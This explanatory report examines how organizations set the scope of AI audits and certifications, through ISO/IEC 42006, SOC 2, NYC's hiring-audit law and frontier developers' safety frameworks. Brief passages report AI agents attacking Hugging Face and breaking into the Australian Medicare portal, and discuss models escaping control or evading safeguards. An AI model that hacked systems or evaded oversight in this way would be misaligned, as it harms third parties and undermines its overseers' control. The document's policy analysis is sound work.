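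ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds AI-specific rules for certifiers. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold any information, such as source code. If it can't audit adequately without that information, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorize product labeling.

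The most important addition requires the certifier to ensure that the client's scope "includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system", in the wording NABCB reproduces. This could stop a company from certifying a chatbot while leaving out the team that trains it. But "the AI system" most naturally means the system the company has put forward for certification. On that reading, the rule does not force the company to add a second product. A stricter certifier could argue that a company's riskiest product is always significant, but the wording does not clearly support this.

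Under another rule, if a certified system shares something with activities outside the scope, such as the computers it runs on, the client must include that connection in its risk assessment. The certifier would therefore consider whether a fault in an uncertified product could damage the certified one, but would not have to consider whether the uncertified product harms third parties.

"Misleading" usually means that a scope statement claims too much. In *Question 36.10 Scopes of Certification* (2018), European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considered a furniture remover whose ISO 9001 quality certificate also listed four British standards for removal and storage services. It advised against accepting this wording because readers could think the certifier had checked the removals themselves against those standards. A company that certifies one product and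 names it accurately has not claimed too much, even though a reader may not know that it also makes a more dangerous one.

If a certifier refuses, the public may never hear about it. The certifier must explain its reasons to the client but keep most other information about the client confidential.

### SOC 2 reports

Many software companies also have a SOC 2 report. To produce it, an accountant follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and examines the company's controls over a service it provides to other organizations. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

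The company's management writes a description of the system, and this description sets the boundary of the examination. Nine criteria specify what it must contain. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) identifies two that were then new, which require the company to disclose its main commitments about the service and any system incidents. EY (2022) explains that the controls themselves are judged against a separate set of criteria.

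The criteria for controls fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report can cover "one or more" of them, as the Journal of Accountancy wrote when the format was new. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. None of the five categories covers whether a chatbot spreads false claims or whether strangers can use it to digitally undress someone in a photograph.

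Management also chooses how to treat subcontractors. Suppose a firm sells a meeting-summary tool that runs on another company's language model. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor tests the model company's relevant controls too. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor leaves those controls out and examines how the firm monitors the model company, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.

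Accountants do not have to offer this choice. The AICPA has another type of examination, for an organization's whole cybersecurity program, in which management is responsible for every control, including those that contractors perform, and the description must cover them all. Written evidence published by the US Department of Labor (2022) compares the two examinations.

SOC 2 is meant to reassure customers about a service, so it would be unfair to criticize it for not measuring AI harms. It can also protect outsiders. If a law firm uploads a witness's medical records to an AI tool, the controls that keep the firm's files confidential also protect the witness. The problem arises only if someone learns that an AI product has passed an independent audit and assumes the auditor examined the AI's effects on people.

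### What three AI developers have had certified

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products are in scope for which audits. The version of July 28, 2026, has a table of eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the programming assistant Codex. The audits are SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. Six of the products have all three, and the other two have two of them. A second table lists two government products, which have passed federal and Texas security programs for cloud services. The consumer version of ChatGPT is in neither table, and there is no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

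OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists security, availability, confidentiality and privacy as covered by the company's SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026, but not processing integrity. It also lists the parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments as compliant with PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. So OpenAI has put part of ChatGPT in scope for an audit that is of obvious interest to payment partners.

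Anthropic has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The support page that lists it, along with ISO 27001 and SOC 2, is about commercial products "such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API". Anthropic directs users of the Free, Pro and Max plans to a different page. The certificate could cover more than the support page suggests, because the page is not a scope statement.

Microsoft has certified its AI products one or a few at a time. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, announced a certificate for the company's office assistant and Copilot Chat, and named Mastermind as the certifier. By 2026, eight products were certified, according to a Polish trade article, CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*. The others include GitHub Copilot, for programmers, and a version of Dragon Copilot for radiologists.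 The article's list does not include the free Copilot chatbot for the general public.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's 2026 audit produced no adverse findings. This is a good result for how the product is managed, but it does not cover what customers do with it. Microsoft tells customers who want their own use of Copilot certified that they must hire an assessor to examine their own controls. If an employer uses Copilot to shortlist job applicants, Microsoft's certificate does not show that the employer treats those applicants properly.

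These scopes show that developers can certify some products and not others, and that the products they name are mostly ones that organizations buy. They do not prove that anyone chose a scope to hide harm. A bank can refuse to buy software without a certificate, while few people demand one from a free chatbot, so a company with a limited budget would naturally start with the products it sells to customers like banks. Microsoft's growing list suggests that it is certifying its products gradually, although a company avoiding its riskiest products could produce the same list. Establishing intent would require evidence of how the company chose its scope, such as its correspondence with the certifier. A product without a certificate may still have been checked, because the developer's own safety framework may apply to the model behind it.

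### An invented company with a narrow scope

Brindle is an invented company with two products. Brindle Desk is an office assistant that summarizes documents and drafts emails, and 300 firms pay for it. Brindle Pictures is a free image generator with five million users. Both run in the same data center. Several of the 300 firms ask whether Brindle has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so Brindle gets one.

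Real scope statements are often quite specific. ServiceNow, a business software company, describes a certificate for the management system behind its AI features, "in the role of an AI producer and AI provider", and gives the version and date of its statement of applicability. Brindle's certificate follows the same pattern:

> The AI management system supporting the design, development and provision of Brindle Desk to business customers, in the role of AI producer and AI provider, in accordance with the statement of applicability, version 1.0, dated March 2, 2026.

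Every word is true. The certificate nevertheless leaves out a great deal:

| Harm | Why the certificate does not cover it |
|---|---|
| A teenager uses Brindle Pictures to make a fake nude of a classmate | The image generator is outside the scope |
| Fake photographs from Brindle Pictures make voters doubt real ones | Brindle does not have to assess the generator's effects on society |
| An experimental Brindle agent breaks into a hospital's server | The agent is not part of Brindle Desk |
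| Software that Brindle uses for its own hiring rejects good applicants | Brindle is a user of AI here, and the scope covers it only as a producer and provider |
| Image generation strains the local power grid | Brindle has to assess only the electricity that Brindle Desk uses |

The certificate partly covers harm from Brindle Desk itself. If it is foreseeable that a client will use the assistant to rank job applicants, Brindle has to assess how this could affect the applicants. But Brindle may decide that the risk is acceptable, and the certificate does not cover the client's hiring procedures.

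The certifier would have little reason to refuse Brindle's scope statement, because it names one product and describes it accurately. The certifier might ask whether heavy use of the image generator could slow down Brindle Desk, since the two share a data center. If Brindle had asked for a certificate for "the AI management system of Brindle", the certifier would have had to audit both products or reject the wording.

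The rules also limit Brindle's advertising. Brindle may not put the certificate on the Brindle Pictures website, because clients must not imply that a certificate applies to activities outside its scope. It also may not call Brindle Desk a certified product, because the certifier assessed the management system and not the product. If Brindle does either, the certifier must act, for example by demanding a correction or withdrawing the certificate.

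If Brindle added Brindle Pictures to the scope, it would have to assess how fake nudes affect the people in them, decide how serious the risk is by its own criteria, and choose controls. That would be an improvement, because an auditor would see the assessment and could challenge a careless one. But the certificate would show only that Brindle has a process for managing the risk and follows it. A parent could not learn from it how many fake nudes the generator still makes.

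## Why organizations may leave these harms out

An organization that chooses its own audit scope has a financial reason to leave out harm to outsiders, whatever its staff intend. The argument runs as follows:

1. The organization pays for whatever the audit includes, both the auditor's time and the cost of fixing what the auditor finds.
2. When the organization harms outsiders, it bears only part of the cost.
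3. People who read the result rarely notice what the audit left out.
4. No rule forces the organization to include the harm.
5. So organizations that set their own scope will tend to leave out harm to outsiders, and will do so more often than they leave out harm to themselves or their customers.

The conclusion describes a tendency, so a few companies that choose to include these harms would not refute it. It also depends on organizations responding to costs, which most companies do, though a determined safety team can sometimes get its way even when the company loses money as a result.

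### The argument as an inequality

For one kind of harm over one year, let:

- *C* be the cost of including the harm in the audit and acting on the findings
- *H* be the harm this would prevent, in dollars
- *r* be the share of *H* that would otherwise come back to the organization through lawsuits, lost sales and bad publicity, from 0 to 1
- *B* be the extra income from buyers who value a wider audit
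- *P* be the expected penalty for leaving the harm out, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it

The organization saves money by leaving the harm out if

*C* > *rH* + *B* + *P*

Society gains from including a harm in the audit whenever the harm, *H*, is greater than the cost of including it, *C*. The organization's interest conflicts with society's when *C* is less than *H* but more than what the organization would get back.

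Suppose a company, such as the invented Brindle, could add fake nudes to the audit of its image generator for $300,000 a year, and this would prevent $2 million of harm. Buyers would reward the wider audit with $50,000 of extra business, and no rule requires it, so *P* is zero. (All these figures are made up.)

| Situation | What the company gets back | What it pays | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
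| Victims cannot sue, and bad publicity returns 5 percent of the harm | $150,000 | $300,000 | Leave the harm out |
| The same harm falls on customers, who cancel or sue, returning 60 percent | $1,250,000 | $300,000 | Include it |
| Outside victims can sue, returning 30 percent | $650,000 | $300,000 | Include it |
| Outside victims can sue, and the audit report helps them win | $650,000 | $700,000 | Leave the harm out |

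In the last row, the audit report adds $400,000 of expected legal costs because it proves that the company knew about the problem. Without those legal costs, the company would include the harm as soon as it bore more than 12.5 percent of the cost. A legislature that raises damages may therefore encourage a wider audit by increasing the company's liability for causing harm, but also discourage one by increasing its liability for having documented the harm.

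The inequality makes the choice look more informed than it usually is. A company often cannot estimate *H* without investigating, so if its initial guess is too low, it may decide not to investigate and never discover the mistake.

### How much of the cost comes back

The share of a harm that returns to the organization, *r*, varies a great deal. X restricted Grok's image generation after a public outcry, although the women in the pictures were not paying for them. But a programmer who finds fewer public answers on Stack Overflow has nobody to sue and may not know why. For systemic harms, *r* is probably close to zero.

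Rejected job applicants are somewhere in between. They can sue under discrimination law if they find out that software rejected them and can show a pattern. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically screened out older applicants, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the case as the first over algorithmic hiring bias. The software was unusually crude, and a tool that scored older applicants a little lower would be much harder to catch.

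### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main evidence from AI, because it required an audit but largely let employers decide whether the requirement applied to them. Since July 2023, an employer that uses a covered tool has had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this standard under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion.

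Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 40 percent of the weight, interviews 35 percent and references 25 percent, so it must publish an audit. The other gives the score 35 percent and interviews 40 percent, so it doesn't have to. Both could reject the same applicant because of the same low score. The law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role.

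Part of this came from lobbying. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with auditors and others who knew how the city had drafted the law. One interviewee blamed larger employment companies for narrowing the scope. Lawmakers had also planned to put the duty on the vendors that build the tools, but later moved it to employers.

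In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

The students found no published audit for about 95 percent of employers, but Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know how many of these employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was not covered, or might still be waiting for an auditor. It might also have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself, posted them somewhere obscure, or notified applicants by email, which the students could not see. Wright and colleagues use the term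 "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer had to publish anything.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Their answers show how they used their discretion but not whether they used it correctly, and employers with something to hide may have been less likely to answer. One company had stopped using hiring software for New York jobs but still used it elsewhere. If its human recruiters are fairer than the software, the law helped New York applicants without producing an audit.

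The interviews make two of the less innocent explanations more credible. An auditor told Groves that clients and prospective clients had looked at the law's definition and decided it didn't cover them. Auditors also described preparing audits that clients then chose not to publish. An interviewee who had worked at a vendor said that everybody was scared to publish an impact ratio below the 0.8 warning line, because "It's basically grounds for a lawsuit". This is an example of the last row of the table above. Most of the interviewees sell audits or related services, though, and would benefit from a law that covered more employers.

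The expected penalty was too small to outweigh that fear. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a federal case or private lawsuit could cost much more. But the city also had to detect the violation. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about such tools never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. If the agency caught only one violation in 17, even an employer it had chosen to review would face an expected fine of at most about $32,000.

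The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says the agency's new commissioner is taking a more aggressive approach to enforcement in general. If employers now publish many more audits, weak enforcement was probably a large part of the problem. Otherwise, the definition is more to blame. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect "employees", a word that does not obviously include the people the tools reject.

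### Whether employers hid bad results

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. They suspected that employers were publishing favorable audits and withholding the others, but could not prove it.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, made up of every audit they could find up to early November 2024. It contained 116 audits from 44 reports, and 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict much less than they seem to, because a single audit contains many ratios. One published example has 23, covering sex, race and their combinations. If each ratio independently had the nine-in-386 chance of being low, about 42 percent of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. This comparison is rough because real ratios are not independent.

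The 53 percent figure counts against the idea that employers suppress every unflattering audit, but we cannot tell from it how many they suppressed, or what happened at employers that never commissioned one. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, although much of that software may not meet the law's definition.

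### What readers notice

The evidence that readers overlook exclusions is indirect, because none of these studies asked readers what they thought an audit had covered. But it does show that exclusions would be hard to notice. The Cornell students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages. According to Wright and colleagues, none of the reports the students found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

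People also describe these audits as broader than they are, and the law encourages this by calling a handful of ratios a "bias audit". When the law took effect, one news outlet reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants.

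Critics call it "audit-washing" when an audit distracts from, or excuses, the harms it was supposed to prevent. A narrow scope alone isn't audit-washing, and a company that publishes a few ratios and describes them accurately has misled nobody. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, link audit-washing to opinion shopping, in which a client looks for the auditor most likely to give a favorable opinion. They report that strict independence standards become a business risk for an auditor when clients can hire a less strict one. They work for BABL AI, which sells New York bias audits, so they have direct experience of this competition and a commercial interest in stricter rules.

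Professional buyers read scope statements more carefully than job applicants do. A bank's security team may well read the one on a supplier's certificate line by line, but it is checking that the certificate covers the product the bank wants. It has little reason to ask about the supplier's free image generator, which the bank will never use.

### Who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on auditors' incentives, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Among the 473 plants in the experiment, one group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had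 some of the readings measured again. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on auditors to report false readings.

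The Gujarat experiment tested the effect of who chooses and pays the auditor, not who sets the scope. Auditors in both groups had to measure the same pollutants, so plants could not narrow the scope. The results show that a mandated scope is not enough to ensure accurate reporting if the auditee controls the auditor. They don't show that an independent auditor would widen a scope the auditee had written. It seems likely that auditors who will misreport a number for a client will also accept a scope that suits the client, since doing so doesn't require a lie, but the Gujarat data cannot confirm this.

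### Certificates and real practice

In related work, researchers have studied whether companies certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, behave any differently. They call a certification symbolic if the company writes the required documents and passes the audit but carries on as before.

Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organizations in Canada and found many procedures that existed largely for the auditors and had little to do with daily work. Nine organizations are too few to show how common the problem is. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found a more favorable result. Certified facilities complied better with air pollution rules, even after a statistical adjustment for the possibility that cleaner facilities are more likely to seek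 certification.

Both findings can be true. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that, among facilities with the same certificate, those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. So a certificate carries some information on average, but it doesn't show whether a particular facility implemented the standard well.

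These studies take the certificate's boundary as given, so a company that certified its cleanest plant and left out its dirtiest could look like a success in their data. No well-known study has tested the argument about scope directly for AI. To do so, a researcher would have to collect many companies' scope statements, list the products each company left out, and check whether those products do more harm to outsiders than the certified ones.

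The nearest evidence is Gerchick and colleagues' finding that almost every New York audit covered only the groups the law requires, which are based on sex, race and ethnicity. Employers could have added age or disability, but hardly any did, so a standard New York audit would have missed the age discrimination in the iTutorGroup case. The inequality predicts this, but auditors also lacked data. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex data were missing for some applicants, and employers probably know even less about disability.

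### Doubts about the argument

Buyers, insurers and courts may all demand wider scopes. In *Firm Self-regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that Chinese companies certified to the ISO 9000 quality standards took the standard more seriously when customers monitored them and might punish failure. But customers mostly monitor what affects them. An insurer has a better reason to care about harm to outsiders, because it pays when they win in court, so it may insist on an audit before it sells a policy. If outsiders can't sue, however, the insurer loses that reason, and if they can, it may exclude AI claims from the policy instead.

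Courts can change the result more directly by raising *r*. State bills in New York would let applicants sue employers and the tools' developers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips. But as the hiring law showed, fear of lawsuits can also lead an employer to withhold an audit.

It is also uncertain whether narrow audits are bad. Like Raji and colleagues, Lam and colleagues favor a precise scope, in their case because it lets people measure how well an audit was done and compare it with others. They also warn that an audit with too broad a scope may be too weak to change anything. An auditor with 40 working days can spend ten on each of four harms or two on each of twenty, and a company with a serious problem might prefer the second plan because a two-day check is more likely to miss it.

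This is a good reason for narrow audits, but it doesn't settle who should choose their subject. A company could commission a rigorous audit of its least harmful product every year. Lam and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that auditors will just tick boxes if the legal requirements are too restrictive. They think New York's law has this problem because it specifies ratios in detail and does not require anyone to fix the bias.

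BABL AI's own practice is a partial counterexample to the argument. In its New York audits, it checks the ratios, but it also asks who in the company is responsible for bias and whether the company has assessed the tool's risks. Lam and colleagues give the example of hiring software that lists candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact the people on page one. A risk assessment could reveal this, and the auditor could then ask whether the company's ratios accounted for it. So an auditor can sometimes examine more than the law requires, at least for clients who don't go to another auditor.

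Finally, an auditee may object that it can't answer for what it doesn't control. Most employers in New York lease their hiring tools and can't see the training data or retrain the model. Even their auditors struggled to get the data, and one told Groves of having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor." It would be unfair to expect an employer to explain why somebody else's model gives low scores to good applicants.

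But the employer can count whom the tool rejected, change the cutoff score or stop using the tool. Similarly, a chatbot's developer cannot control what voters believe, but it can measure how often the chatbot gives them false information about an election. Lack of control is a much stronger reason to limit what an auditee must fix than to excuse it from measuring its own contribution to the harm. In New York, the vendors had the most control over the models, but the final law did not require them to audit anything.

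## Which dangers AI developers choose to assess

The companies that build the largest AI models test them for some dangers, mostly by choice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the company tracks and what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. The EU's code of practice and some state laws now influence these documents, but the companies still write most of the lists themselves. Although a safety framework isn't an audit, it matters for audit scope because outside auditors mostly check how well a company handles the dangers it already tracks.

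### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, OpenAI describes how the capability could lead to severe harm and sets two capability thresholds, "High" for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and "Critical" for models that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

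Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it chose in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that can ask for slower checks such as laboratory studies. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them even during development. The group recommends whether to go ahead, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

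The procedure can lead a company to delay major training. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that a coming OpenAI model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. A danger that isn't on the list has no threshold, so it cannot trigger this procedure.

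### What the five developers track

The table compares OpenAI's list with four others from 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February), and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August). Developers revise these documents often, so the table may not match every company's current list.

| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI that speeds up AI research | Models that escape control | Large-scale manipulation of people |
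|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Under research | Removed |
| Anthropic | Tracked | Watched, without a threshold | Tracked | Part of the AI research category | Not tracked |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Early approach | Tracked |
| Meta | Tracked | Tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| xAI | Tracked | Tracked | Not tracked | Tracked | Not tracked |

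Anthropic has since started publishing risk reports, and its August 2026 report has a separate section on misalignment, which means models acting against their developers' intentions.

Most of the people these lists protect are third parties. A person killed in a chemical attack that a terrorist planned with a chatbot took no part in the conversation, and a hospital whose servers a model breaks into may not be any AI company's customer. Developers therefore do consider harm to outsiders when it is sudden and enormous, perhaps because a catastrophe could also ruin the company, and perhaps because the people who write these documents fear one.

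None of the five lists has a category for smaller harms to third parties, such as fake nudes of real people or software wrongly rejecting job applicants. The lists also omit almost all systemic harms. The clearest exception is Google DeepMind's category for manipulation. A model crosses the category's threshold if it can substantially and systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, enough to cause extra harm on a severe scale.

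### How OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had a scale from "low" to "critical", and OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk, as Fortune (2025) reported.

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its framework, which left out persuasion. OpenAI said the framework now covered only dangers that met a specific definition of severe harm and a set of criteria, which persuasion did not. It also thought that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for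 political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

To qualify for tracking, a danger must now meet five criteria:

- *Plausible:* somebody can identify a path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe:* the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
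- *Net new:* nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly prevent it from following.

OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria persuasion failed. Measurability seems the weakest reason for dropping it, since Hackenburg and colleagues later measured how persuasive chatbots are, although testing whether a chatbot can change someone's mind about a tax is different from testing whether it can swing an election. Persuasion might also count as net new, because Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost somewhat less per persuaded voter than traditional methods.

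Severity is a better reason to exclude persuasion. If a chatbot campaign swung an election, nobody would die as a direct result, and there is no agreed way to put a price on the harm. The last criterion is even harder for persuasion to meet, because trust in news and elections usually erodes slowly and people may be able to repair it. The same criterion would exclude most other systemic harms. For example, programmers stopped posting public answers on Stack Overflow over many months, so that harm would not count as "instantaneous".

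The new version split experts, according to Fortune. Some praised its clearer categories and its stronger emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded a nonprofit to detect political deepfakes, said downgrading persuasion was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that the downgrade ignored the people most at risk, such as children and people in authoritarian states.

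OpenAI also created a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. As a middle option, it could have moved persuasion there too, which would have committed it to keep developing tests and to share summaries of its findings where feasible.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the 2024 elections and did not find the widespread, effective deception that many people had predicted, which partly supports OpenAI's decision to stop tracking. But the appeal to "systemic or societal" solutions is a weak reason to stop, because OpenAI can still measure its own contribution even though it can't protect the information environment alone.

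OpenAI was still applying the Preparedness Framework when it classified Astra in September 2026. It had said in August that it would change the framework, partly "to better reflect the capabilities of future models". Its account of those plans covers monitoring, alignment and security, but does not mention persuasion.

### Internal models and other boundaries

A company that lists dangers must also decide which models to test for them. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as agents it uses only internally if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. The framework therefore covered some internal models, at least on paper, more than a year before one of OpenAI's research agents broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

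OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, and had not monitored all runs in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) of models above a certain capability. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a company a reason to limit what it monitors.

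Several other rules in the framework limit what OpenAI tests or how much protection it must provide:

- A model that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe it has become significantly more capable.
- If it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.
- OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and their work concerns the tracked categories.
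- If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own. It must say so publicly, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

The last rule is like the case of the thirteen data centers, because once one company releases a dangerous model, every other company's contribution looks smaller.

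Who does the testing also matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, turned some of this practice into a shared promise. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes its four layers:

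1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

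The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. The companies may add other dangers but are not required to. They choose their own thresholds, tests and auditors, and have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

The first layer largely determines the scope of the others, because the external auditor assesses the controls the company has set up. If a company has a control against bioweapons but none against fake nudes, an auditor could complete the third layer without examining any images.

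The accord creates no legal duties, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favorable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system.

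Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules about who may assess would probably bring it business. Her objection is still correct, but most of her proposals, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts, concern the auditor. She also wants reports to state their scope clearly. That would help a careful reader notice that an assessment left out fake nudes, but it would not add them to the assessment.

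### Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had already made more ambitious promises. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of each company's own risk teams. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company.

Krywko interviewed two skeptics for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. But he worries that auditors who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticize their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural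 capture".

METR published its first review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Drawing on extensive non-public data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

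Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This worry is plausible for a report on how to speed up AI research, but outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

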